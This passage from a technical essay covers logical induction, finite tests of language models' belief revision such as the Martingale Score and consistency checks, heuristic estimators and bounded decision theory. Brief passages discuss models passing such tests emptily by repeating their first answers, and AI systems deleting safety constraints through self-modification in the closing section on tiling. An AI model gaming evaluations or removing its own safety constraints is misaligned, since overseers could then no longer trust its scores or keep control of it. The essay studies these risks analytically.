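The credences also converge. For any sentence x, there is a large finite set of sentences such that x or its negation will almost certainly come up before anything outside the set. Eventually nature will have announced all the logical relations within the set that it ever will, and later announcements will hardly change the credence in x. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. The agent can compute its credences to any desired accuracy in finite time.

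This result means that a computable agent can learn from proofs by conditioning, provided that it conditions on the fact of the announcement as well as its content. Convergence alone is therefore not a reason to give up a prior.

But this protection is weak. As a comment below *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out, the values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a μ above 0.01. For every other sentence, the floor is at most 1%, so the guarantee still allows its probability to swing across nearly the whole range. The prior also treats future announcements as draws from the same fixed distribution, whatever has happened so far, so even after a thousand misleading theorems in a row, it doesn't account for the possibility that someone is choosing them.

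It is also unclear how such a prior could learn patterns before the proofs arrive, as an inductor does. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel tries to add this ability. The agent would sample programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit, discard those that reject the theorems seen so far, and use the rest to shape its expectations. Appel admits that the argument for its good behaviour is partly handwaving, and a later note identifies a gap. A rule can reject both a sentence and its negation, which leads the agent to expect that a rule that has always held will eventually fail. Appel also objects to the truth-table requirement in Eisenstat's prior because it rules out uncertainty about formulas too large to check in a reasonable time. In 2018, Demski still considered logical induction the best available treatment of logical uncertainty.

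### What remains without conditioning

In an online discussion, a critic asked Demski what would be left if the prior went. On radical probabilism, the critic argued, an agent only has to avoid Dutch books, and a Dutch book is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. Ideally, the bookmaker could use whatever the agent could have known. Nobody has a general account of what an agent could have known, so the theory falls back on what the agent actually believes and leaves the harder question to whoever designs the agent. Logical induction does answer that question, by limiting the bookmaker to strategies that can be computed in polynomial time. But the critic thought people accept this limit because an algorithm meets it, in which case they could have studied the algorithm without bringing in Dutch books.

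Demski replied that the criterion came first and the construction followed soon after. He added that without the criterion, the inductor's properties would be a disorganised list with no explanation of why one algorithm has them all. Most of the proofs use the criterion directly, which supports his point. He also conceded that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization" of the Bayesian view, since he requires calibration and convergence as well.

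The reply defends logical induction better than it defends Jeffrey. An agent could treat all propositions as independent, expect never to change its mind, and never change it. Such an agent would be safe from every Dutch book and would satisfy the reflection principle. Jeffrey could say only that its judgments are bad by the standards people have built up from experience.

But a subjective Bayesian is in a similar position. If their prior treats every draw from an urn as independent, with a 50% chance of black, they can condition perfectly on a thousand black balls in a row and still give the next one a 50% chance of being black. Conditioning rules out a change of mind only relative to a prior and a list of possible observations. If the agent may supply both afterwards, it rules out almost nothing, as the cloth example shows. The rule has more force for someone who writes both down in advance,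 because other people can then check whether they followed it. Jeffrey's agent makes no such commitment. An inductor's program is fixed in advance and others can run it, but no finite record of its prices could show that it had violated the logical induction criterion.

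## Standards for a finite AI system that learns by thinking

Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can change their answers without receiving new evidence. If a user asks one for the probability that a conjecture is true, then tells it to write out its reasoning and give the probability again, the second figure often differs from the first. The logical induction criterion was designed for reasoners that change their minds in this way, but it can't be used to judge an actual system, because such a system will only ever answer finitely many questions.

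Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a Garrabrant inductor's prices on finitely many days, however badly, leaves it an inductor. This holds even though traders' later orders can depend on the changed prices. If a trader could exploit the changed market, a programmer could copy the changed prices into the trader's program so that it placed the same orders in the original market. It would pay different prices only on the changed days, so its winnings would differ by at most a fixed amount, and it would exploit the original market too.

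Any record of ten million answers, however absurd, could be the start of a Garrabrant inductor, because LIA could set all the later prices. Ten million excellent answers could be the start of a market that prices every sentence at 50 cents from then on, which would not be a Garrabrant inductor. The criterion therefore can't be used to judge a system that a developer will one day switch off.

Radical probabilism has the same problem. Demski holds in *Radical Probabilism* that no single change of credence is irrational, but that it is irrational for an agent's credences never to settle. No finite record can show that they never will. Coherence applies to a single day's credences, but every system that has not yet worked out all of mathematics fails it. A usable standard has to be stricter than the criterion and more lenient than coherence.

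### Limits on what a trader can win

After any finite number of days, the copy of trader k with budget b can have won at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars from LIA. For the first trader on the list with a budget of $1, the limit is $12. If that trader won $20 from a record of prices, the record could not have come from LIA with that list, but it could have come from LIA with the same traders in another order or from a different inductor. A finite standard therefore has to specify which strategies to check and how much each may win, which the criterion does not do.

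A short list of strategies gives tighter limits on what each can win. Suppose a designer cares about ten strategies, allows each to lose at most $1, and gives each a tenth of the trading firm's weight. The market maker keeps the firm's gains below $1, as before. If one strategy wins G dollars while the other nine lose as much as they can, the firm has G/10 − 9/10 dollars, so G must be less than 19. Over 10,000 questions, that is less than a fifth of a cent per question. With 1,000 strategies, the same calculation lets one strategy win almost $2,000, or 20 cents per question, which rules out very little. Checking more strategies this way therefore requires a longer record to get a useful limit.

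Errors can also be compared with a named set of predictors, without any betting. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

Here Y is the true value, f(Y) is the estimate, and E is the average over a specified collection of problems. This condition provably holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not lower its average squared error. If the condition holds for every predictor X in a set, the estimator is called multiaccurate.

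For example, 1,229 of the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 are prime. A system that gives every number a 12.29% chance of being prime has an average error of zero. But nearly a quarter of the odd numbers are prime, and only one even number is. If X is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the average above is about 0.06 instead of 0, and anyone who looks at the last digit can improve on the system's answers. The test requires the system only to do as well as the listed predictors allow, not to know which numbers are prime.

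The unbiasedness theorems for inductors have a similar form, with weights in place of X, but they guarantee a zero average only in the limit. A tester can estimate Christiano and colleagues' average from a finite sample if the true answers are available.

### Forecasting a system's revisions

The martingale property provides a test that doesn't require knowing the true answers. If someone who has seen only a system's first answer can forecast which way the system will revise it, the system could have used the same forecast to improve that answer.

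He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, carry out the test with a linear regression:

revision = slope × first answer + constant + error

The slope is the Martingale Score. Suppose a system answers 400 questions, with equal numbers of first answers at each of four levels:

| First answer | Average answer after reasoning | Average revision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | −6 points |
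| 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| 80% | 86% | +6 points |

Each extra 20 points in the first answer adds four points to the revision, so the slope is 0.2. A trader who knows nothing about the subject could buy every $1 ticket that the system first prices at 80 cents, sell it after the system has reasoned, and gain an average of six cents on each.

He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment, meaning a tendency to move further in the direction one already favored. But the slope can't show whether the first or last answer is less accurate. Suppose the system moves every claim it first put at 80% to 86%. If 86% of those claims are true, the first answers were too cautious and the reasoning corrected them. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, falls from 0.124 to 0.120. If only 80% are true, the reasoning made the system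 overconfident, and the Brier score rises from 0.160 to 0.164. The slope is the same in both cases, but the word "entrenchment" fits only the second.

A slope of zero doesn't prove that the martingale property holds, either. If a system raised every answer by ten points, the whole shift would appear in the regression's constant and the slope would be zero. If a system gave equal numbers of answers at 20%, 50% and 80%, then raised the 20% and 80% answers by five points and lowered the 50% answers by ten, both the slope and the constant would be zero, although the revisions would be easy to predict. It is safer to also check the average revision for each level of first answer.

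Failing the test doesn't prove incoherence. The martingale property concerns what an agent expects, whereas a tester measures what happens on a particular set of questions. Suppose a coherent agent thinks half of the claims on a list are true, when in fact 70% are. It starts at 50% on each, finds out the answers, and ends at 70% on average. Given its beliefs, it was reasonable to expect no change on average, but its opinion about the list was mistaken. If it repeated the mistake on list after list, an observer could reasonably fault it for not learning.

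### Noise and selected questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give 48% in one run and 52% in the next. This noise biases the test, because when the first answer is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower.

Suppose a system's underlying first credences have a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true slope is 0.2, the regression will on average give

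(0.2 × 20² − 10²) / (20² + 10²) = −0.04

The noise has completely hidden the drift. A tester can reduce the problem by asking for the first answer in two separate runs, using one as the predictor and measuring the revision from the other. The average result is then 80/500, or 0.16, which is still too low but much closer to the true value.

Small samples are another source of error. If the standard deviation is about 15 points for revisions around the fitted line and 20 for first answers, a sample of 100 questions gives the slope a standard error of 0.075, which is too large to reliably detect a true slope of 0.04. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 1,400 questions.

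The choice of questions can also make a system appear to drift when it does not. A well-calibrated system might start at 50% on every claim and move to 70% or 30% equally often, so that its average revision is zero. But if a tester keeps only the claims that turned out to be true, the system will have moved up on 70% of them, and its average final answer will be 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58%. The selection alone would produce an apparent upward drift of eight points.

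Questions based on news reports carry this risk, because most of the events in them happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated questions from news articles. They tried to balance the questions by having a language model change key details, such as the people or places involved, so that more of the answers would be no.

### Experiments on language models' revisions

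Early experiments studied how models learn from evidence outside the model. In what is called in-context learning, a language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its internal settings. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) examined this ability using martingales, and He and colleagues summarize the result as a refutation of the claim that such learning is Bayesian.

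Later results were mixed. According to He and colleagues, Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that models could update in a Bayesian way after seeing many coin flips, even if they started with a biased prior. Linlu Qiu and colleagues found the same year that models did not properly update their estimates of a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation.

In their own experiments, He and colleagues studied the revisions a model makes while reasoning. They tested six models on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, on debatable opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. The model either reasoned step by step, a method called chain of thought, or debated a copy of itself. Each combination of model, instructions and method covered more than 100 questions.

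The table gives the slopes for chain of thought with no special instructions.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every slope except GPT-4o's on forecasting differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. Across all the instructions tested, 51 of 54 chain-of-thought slopes were positive.

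These figures are for a single step of reasoning, and the effect can build up over several. If the average forecasting slope of 0.037 applied at each of ten steps, an answer that started 20 points above the level at which the model tends not to move would end up about 29 points above it. But steps in the same chain are not independent, so a significance test that counted each one separately would overstate how certain the result is.

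Instructions made little difference on average. The mean slope was 0.075 with no instructions, 0.072 when models were told to consider that they might be wrong, and 0.082 when they were told to argue only for their existing view. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. The three negative chain-of-thought slopes all came from models told to argue for their existing view about paper reviews, which is odd if the slope measures stubbornness.

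Debate seemed to help with forecasting, where 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. On paper review, all 18 debate slopes were positive.

Models' stated confidence is often unreliable, so He and colleagues had GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and assign a probability after each step. Their prompt asks for GPT-4o's own assessment as an independent observer, so the slopes may partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to a one-sided argument rather than how the tested model's confidence changed. GPT-4o also received the whole chain at once, so later steps could have influenced its ratings of earlier ones.

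He and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of other judges. Two people rated 20 and 18 of the problems, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. The ratings of three other language models correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.75 and 0.78. This agreement suggests that GPT-4o can identify which answers express high confidence, but all the judges may share a bias in how they respond to arguments.

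He and colleagues also found that setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting. For chain of thought, the fitted Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 at a slope of zero and worse than 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They did not find this relation for paper review, and suggest that conference decisions are too noisy to serve as true answers. They describe the forecasting result as causal, but it comes from a comparison across setups that controls for the model, method, subject and instructions, so another factor could still affect both the slope and the Brier score.

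In their data, reasoning also had a small tendency to move answers closer to the truth. Reasoning can therefore be useful overall even if the direction in which it moves answers is partly predictable, as in the case where the first answers were too cautious.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may not describe current systems. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others overall. He and colleagues did not study such models systematically, so they can't say whether that training reduced its entrenchment.

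### Arbitrage between related questions

Incoherence among a system's answers at one time is easier to measure, because a tester only needs to ask several related questions. Paleka and colleagues did this for language models that forecast events. In their example, a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election.

They measure the error by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. The trader deals with a market maker who pays on a logarithmic scale. Moving the price of a claim from p to q earns the trader ln(q/p) if the claim is true, and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. If exactly one of the two candidates must win and both are priced at 60%, the trader can move both prices to 50%. This loses 0.182 on the winner and gains 0.223 on the loser, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.041.

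A yes-or-no test for Dutch books would fail almost every language model because of random variation between runs. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a set of answers as inconsistent only if it allows a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01, which is about what a trader could earn from a forecaster who gave 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. An error of the same size counts for more near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they are also off by ten points, but they allow a profit of about 0.057.

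They applied ten checks to eight models, using 500 sets of related questions per check for most models. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and their answers all became known after the models' training data ended. The table shows four of the checks. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between inconsistency and the Brier score, so a high figure means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

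| Check | o1-mini's failures, website questions | o1-mini's failures, news questions | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
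| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the simplest check more than half the time. The third check is the closest to the martingale property, since it compares the forecaster's present credence with the average of the credences the forecaster would have after learning whether B is true. That check was a poor guide to accuracy by this measure.

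With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Some of this may reflect general ability, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that doesn't test consistency, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same forecasts. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested only a small selection of forecasters.

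If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the prices a trader would have moved them to. The new answers were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks. By their formulas, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the last check in the table because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and it fails two others that involve similar sums or products. On the news questions, those three checks correlated most strongly with accuracy, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.75. A check is less likely to detect real knowledge if an uninformative forecaster can pass it.

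These checks are useful mainly because testers don't have to wait for the answers. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, which testers can use to compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

### Estimators that update on arguments

An AI system may also need to revise an estimate as it works through arguments one at a time. Mathematicians often reach confident estimates without a proof. For instance, about one in a billion whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers there probably contain about 1,000 primes, although proving anything close to this might be infeasible.

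Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that does this kind of reasoning. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). It works out what those arguments imply about Y but, like a program that checks proofs, doesn't search for arguments itself.

In their running example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each should count as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

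Their main principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One formal version, iterated estimation, requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is a subset of Π. Suppose the estimator has seen only the first proof and has to estimate what it would say after seeing the second. Its answer should be its current estimate of 90.5, even though the second proof will in fact lower the estimate to 90. This is the martingale property with arguments in place of observations. A Garrabrant inductor satisfies something similar in the limit, but an ideal heuristic estimator would satisfy it exactly and from the start.

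Another version, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to expect no correlation between the error in an estimate based on Π and any estimate based on all or part of Π. The juror swayed by closing speeches meets the first requirement but not this one. She expects her error to be negative if she ends at 0.9 and positive if she ends at 0.1, so she expects it to be correlated with her final credence.

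Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat". When asked to estimate its own later estimate, it could recognize the form of the question and repeat its current answer, without having learned anything about how it reasons. A language model could do much the same if it had learned to reply "the same as now" when asked what it would think after more reflection. Testers therefore need to observe a system's actual revisions, not just ask it to predict them.

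This difficulty is one reason Christiano and colleagues turned to accuracy with respect to named predictors, which doesn't involve the estimator's estimates about itself. They tested the idea on two problems and met obstacles in both. The first problem was estimating the average product of certain correlated random quantities. They proved that finding an accurate estimator of a standard linear form is #P-hard even with simple predictors, so mathematicians do not expect any efficient method to exist. The other problem was estimating the permanent, which is calculated by multiplying and adding entries in a square grid of numbers. Ordinary regression gave an estimator that was accurate with respect to three predictors, but it sometimes returned a negative estimate for a grid of positive numbers, whose permanent has to be positive.

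They conclude that this approach is unlikely to lead to the estimator they want, which is one general method that responds sensibly to any argument. That standard is higher than a tester's. Testing the primality estimates is still a valid way to find errors, but the example of the permanent shows that a system can pass such a test for every predictor on the list and still give an answer that a moment's thought would rule out.

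Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator that derives each estimate from the arguments themselves. They contrast this with logical induction, which gives more influence to traders that have done well so far and so may come to rely on a pattern without explaining why it holds. They hope eventually to apply heuristic estimators to neural networks, including those behind language models, using arguments about a network's internal workings to estimate how it will behave.

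### Systems that pass without knowing anything

A system that never revises passes every version of the martingale test, because its revisions are always zero. To see how little this establishes, suppose three systems start at 50% on the same set of claims, half of which are true:

| System | Answer after reasoning | Average revision | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
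| Never revises | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Revises by tossing a coin | 70% or 30%, whatever the truth | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Reasons well | 70% or 30%, and correct about how often each group is true | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A tester can't distinguish the last two by their revisions alone, since both move by 20 points, equally often in each direction. If a system's final answers are well calibrated regardless of its first answers, reasoning should lower its Brier score by the average squared revision, here 0.2² = 0.04. The coin tosser's score rises by the same amount. A tester who knows the answers to some questions can therefore check whether the revisions are as informative as their size implies.

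A system that never revises its beliefs can have a Brier score much worse than 0.25. The reasoner who stays 99% sure that each remote digit of pi is a 9 scores about 0.88 on those claims, compared with 0.09 for a system that always assigns them 10%.

Empty passes like these are a serious risk if developers train systems to do well on the tests. He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score also improves. The check is essential because a model can reach a slope of zero by repeating its first answer. Paleka et al. raise a similar concern about training for consistency, and suggest having a second system search for the questions on which the forecaster is most likely to contradict itself. That would make inconsistency easier to find, but the forecaster's answers could still be consistent and wrong.

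## Acting on beliefs that thinking will change

A system with well-calibrated credences can still make bad choices, because a theory of belief does not settle how to act. The usual rule is to estimate how well things would go given each available action, then take the one with the highest estimate. A Garrabrant inductor's conditional prices can supply these estimates. But an agent that learns by thinking must also decide when to stop thinking and act, and it gets no feedback on its estimates for actions it never takes.

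### When to stop thinking

In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. He applied the distinction to chess programs, among other things. A program that uses most of its time on one move may find the best move but later lose the game because it runs out of time.

A Garrabrant inductor does not calculate whether further thinking is worth the time, and users can't direct LIA to the sentences that a decision depends on. An inductor does assign credences to its own later prices, so an agent could use these to estimate how much another hour of work would change the relevant price. However, those credences are reliable only in the limit, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much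 computation a reasoner will need for a task.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) leaves the problem to the designer, who looks for the best program the machine can run. This standard covers decisions about what to compute, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that such programs are generally hard to design. They also say that no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing time on any problem. Their own theory requires only that an agent learn to choose well over a long series of decisions.

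### A false belief about an untaken action

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that takes either $5 or $10 each day, with utilities of 0.5 and 1 respectively. The agent uses an inductor to estimate its utility given each action, and takes the $5 only if the estimate for the $5 is higher. It ought to learn to take the $10, but with some inductors it takes the $5 forever.

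Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It sells contracts for one cent each. A contract pays $1 if the agent takes the $10 and gets a utility of 1, and the trader refunds the cent if the agent takes the $5. These sales keep the expected utility of taking the $10 close to zero, while the trader holds the estimate for the $5 at its correct value of 0.5, so the agent takes the $5.

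| | Agent takes $5 | Agent takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who sells a contract | $0 | −$0.99 |
| Trader who buys a contract | $0 | +$0.99 |

The misleading trader would lose 99 cents on each contract if the agent ever took the $10, but the trader's bets keep the agent from taking it. A better informed trader can buy the contracts, but it only gets its money back. It never becomes rich enough to correct the price, and the same thing happens the next day.

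The logical induction criterion allows this because a conditional price is a ratio. Suppose "the agent takes $10" costs a tenth of a cent, and "the agent takes $10 and gets a utility of 1" costs a thousandth of a cent. Both sentences are false, so both prices are nearly right. But the conditional price is the second divided by the first, which is 0.01, when the correct conditional credence is 1. As both prices tend to zero, the criterion constrains each of them much more tightly than their ratio.

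In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that some inductors would avoid this mistake. If an inductor always respected truth tables and gave every proved sentence a price of exactly $1, it could use the easy proof that taking $10 yields a utility of 1. But in the interesting decisions, the agent cannot prove what its actions would lead to. It is also unclear how often an ordinary inductor would get stuck like this, since the example needs a trader with unusual wealth. Eisenstat defended such worst-case examples by arguing that an inductor's behavior is hard to analyze precisely.

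### The costs of exploring

An obvious remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In the version Garrabrant considers, the agent takes an action whenever the inductor's price for "the agent takes this action" falls below a small ε, such as one cent. While the agent wrongly prefers the $5, the sentence "the agent takes $10" is then true exactly when its own price is below one cent. As with the earlier sentences about their own prices, the price settles near one cent, and the agent takes the $10 on about 1% of days. The misleading trader loses money on those days, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time.

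This agent will also take a disastrous action about 1% of the time. Garrabrant thinks there is a larger problem, which is that an action taken to explore may have different effects from the same action taken by choice. He illustrates this with a second utility function, in which A is the number of dollars taken and P(A = 5) is the inductor's own credence that the agent will take the $5:

U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

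The agent gains a little by taking the $10 and much more if its inductor expects it to take the $5.

| | Inductor 99% sure of $5 | Inductor 1% sure of $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes $5 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Agent takes $10 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

The inductor cannot predict which days the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change its prediction. Within either column, the $10 is better by 0.005, so the agent learns to take the $10. The inductor learns to predict this, and the agent ends up with about 0.011 a day instead of 0.104. An agent that could choose its habits in advance would choose to take the $5, though some decision theorists would defend taking the $10, since on each day the prediction is already fixed.

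### A secret the agent already knows

Garrabrant's second obstacle arises even if exploration causes no trouble. Each day the agent learns a bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A powerful predictor doesn't know b but can work out what the agent would do in either case. If b is 1, the agent receives a bonus of up to 0.1, proportional to the predictor's credence that the agent would take the $5 if b were 0.

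| Policy | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Take $5 if b = 0 and $10 if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

Before learning b, the agent would prefer the second policy. Once it learns that b is 0, it has no bonus to gain, so it takes the $10. If it learns that b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0. It therefore takes the $10 almost every time and misses the bonus. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. If a person refuses to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, their refusal gives less away when they do have something to hide.

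A Bayesian can solve the problem with updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its prior to choose a policy and then follows that policy whatever it learns. An inductor has no suitable prior for this, because its first prices can be nonsense and its later ones already incorporate some of the computations that the agent would need to ignore. Giving up a fixed prior therefore makes it harder to choose actions, though it doesn't cause the same difficulty for forming beliefs.

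### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

Oesterheld and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent never needs to estimate what reward an untaken action would have produced. In each round, their agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate of the reward for that choice, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the other options. A hypothesis similarly consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for each round.

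A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must meet two conditions. First, it must not overestimate. If e is its estimate and r its reward in each round, then in the limit

((e1 − r1) + (e2 − r2) + ... + (eT − rT)) / T ≤ 0

An agent could satisfy the first condition by always estimating zero, so the second condition concerns the hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must have tested that hypothesis by doing what it recommended in some rounds. The running total of rewards minus promises over those tests must tend to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

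Suppose an agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts a higher reward every day, so the agent has to test it. Each test pays exactly what the hypothesis predicted, so the total difference between actual and predicted rewards stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to keep rejecting it. The agent's estimate must eventually rise to 1. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which means taking the $10 on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

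Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its remaining wealth, whichever is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance so that it never runs out of chances to bid. In their example, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(t × i²) in round t.

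Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, while the second recommends the $10 and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and the first wins the opening tie.

| Round | Bid for $5 | Bid for $10 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

In round 5, the second hypothesis pays 0.52 and receives 1. It then has enough to bid the full reward it promises, and it wins every later round. A hypothesis that promised 1 and delivered nothing would lose its whole bid each time it won. Bad hypotheses can waste only their allowance. Over 10,000 rounds, the allowance for all hypotheses totals about 16, so the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most 0.0016 per round on average. By contrast, the average reward lost by exploring at a fixed rate of 1%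 does not shrink with more rounds.

The promises matter because the agent might test different hypotheses on different kinds of decision. Suppose it chooses from a list of numbers each round and receives the number it picks. One policy picks the largest number, and another sometimes picks a smaller one. If the agent tests the first policy mainly when all the numbers are low, that policy will have the lower average reward. Under the BRIA conditions, the agent compares each policy's reward with what that policy promised for that round, so the low numbers don't count against it.

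### What a BRIA is guaranteed to earn

The main guarantee applies when, in each round t, the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least Lt whenever the agent chooses it, and can efficiently compute Lt. In the limit, a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of Lt. The proof is the same as the argument about the $10. If a hypothesis recommends this option and promises Lt, the option always pays at least that much, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

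A similar theorem covers payoffs that nobody can efficiently predict. Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of pi, either 0 or 1. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to value each one at 0.5, so it takes the digit when the fixed payment is below 0.5 and the fixed payment when it is higher.

BRIAs can also handle a choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot. The first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew in advance which option it would choose would always prefer the other one. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5 because the second option has never paid anything when the BRIA chose it.

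The guarantee depends on what an option pays when the agent takes it, so it does not ensure that the agent gets the larger reward in Garrabrant's example with the inductor's prediction. If the agent takes the $5 only on rare tests, it gets about 0.006 each time. BRIAs do better when the predictor also anticipates the tests.

Other limits are more serious for real agents:

- The guarantees hold only in the limit. With the allowance above, if the hypothesis that favors the $10 were fifth on the list, it would need about 150,000 rounds to outbid the one that favors the $5. If it were tenth, it would need about 3 × 10^21.
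- The theory is myopic. It judges a choice by the reward in that round alone, so it gives an hour of thinking no credit for better decisions later.
- The tests are real actions. A hypothesis that promises a large reward for an irreversible step has to win the auction before anyone finds out that it was wrong.
- A BRIA needs more computation than its hypotheses, as an inductor needs more than its traders. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent would never test it.

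The conditions also leave open much of what happens when two BRIAs interact. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 0.2. This includes steady cooperation, which many theories of learning rule out, but also patterns barely better than mutual defection. In their construction, each agent tests hypotheses such as "defect and expect 1" only in rounds when the other agent responds in the most damaging way. The criterion accepts these as genuine tests, even though the rounds are unrepresentative.

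BRIAs don't replace inductors. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion would also imply inductor-like coherence. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a Garrabrant inductor that randomizes, but they are reluctant to make randomization a requirement of rationality.

### Approving a successor

An agent that can rewrite its own program or build another agent must also decide whether to do so, and that decision depends on how it expects to think later. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* calls research on this question "tiling". A set of properties tiles if, when an agent and its successor both have them, the agent will never choose a modification that removes them. For example, a safety constraint that an AI system would delete at the first opportunity does not tile. Demski calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

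Early work looked for trust based on proof. The reference entry *tiling agents* explains that the original agent would have to prove that whatever its successors conclude is true, and that Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's, is an obstacle to this. Probabilistic trust avoids this obstacle. Under the self-trust theorem, an inductor can also trust its later price without being able to predict it, which is another feature Demski wants. An agent can easily trust a successor if it can foresee everything the successor will do, but then it has little reason to build one.

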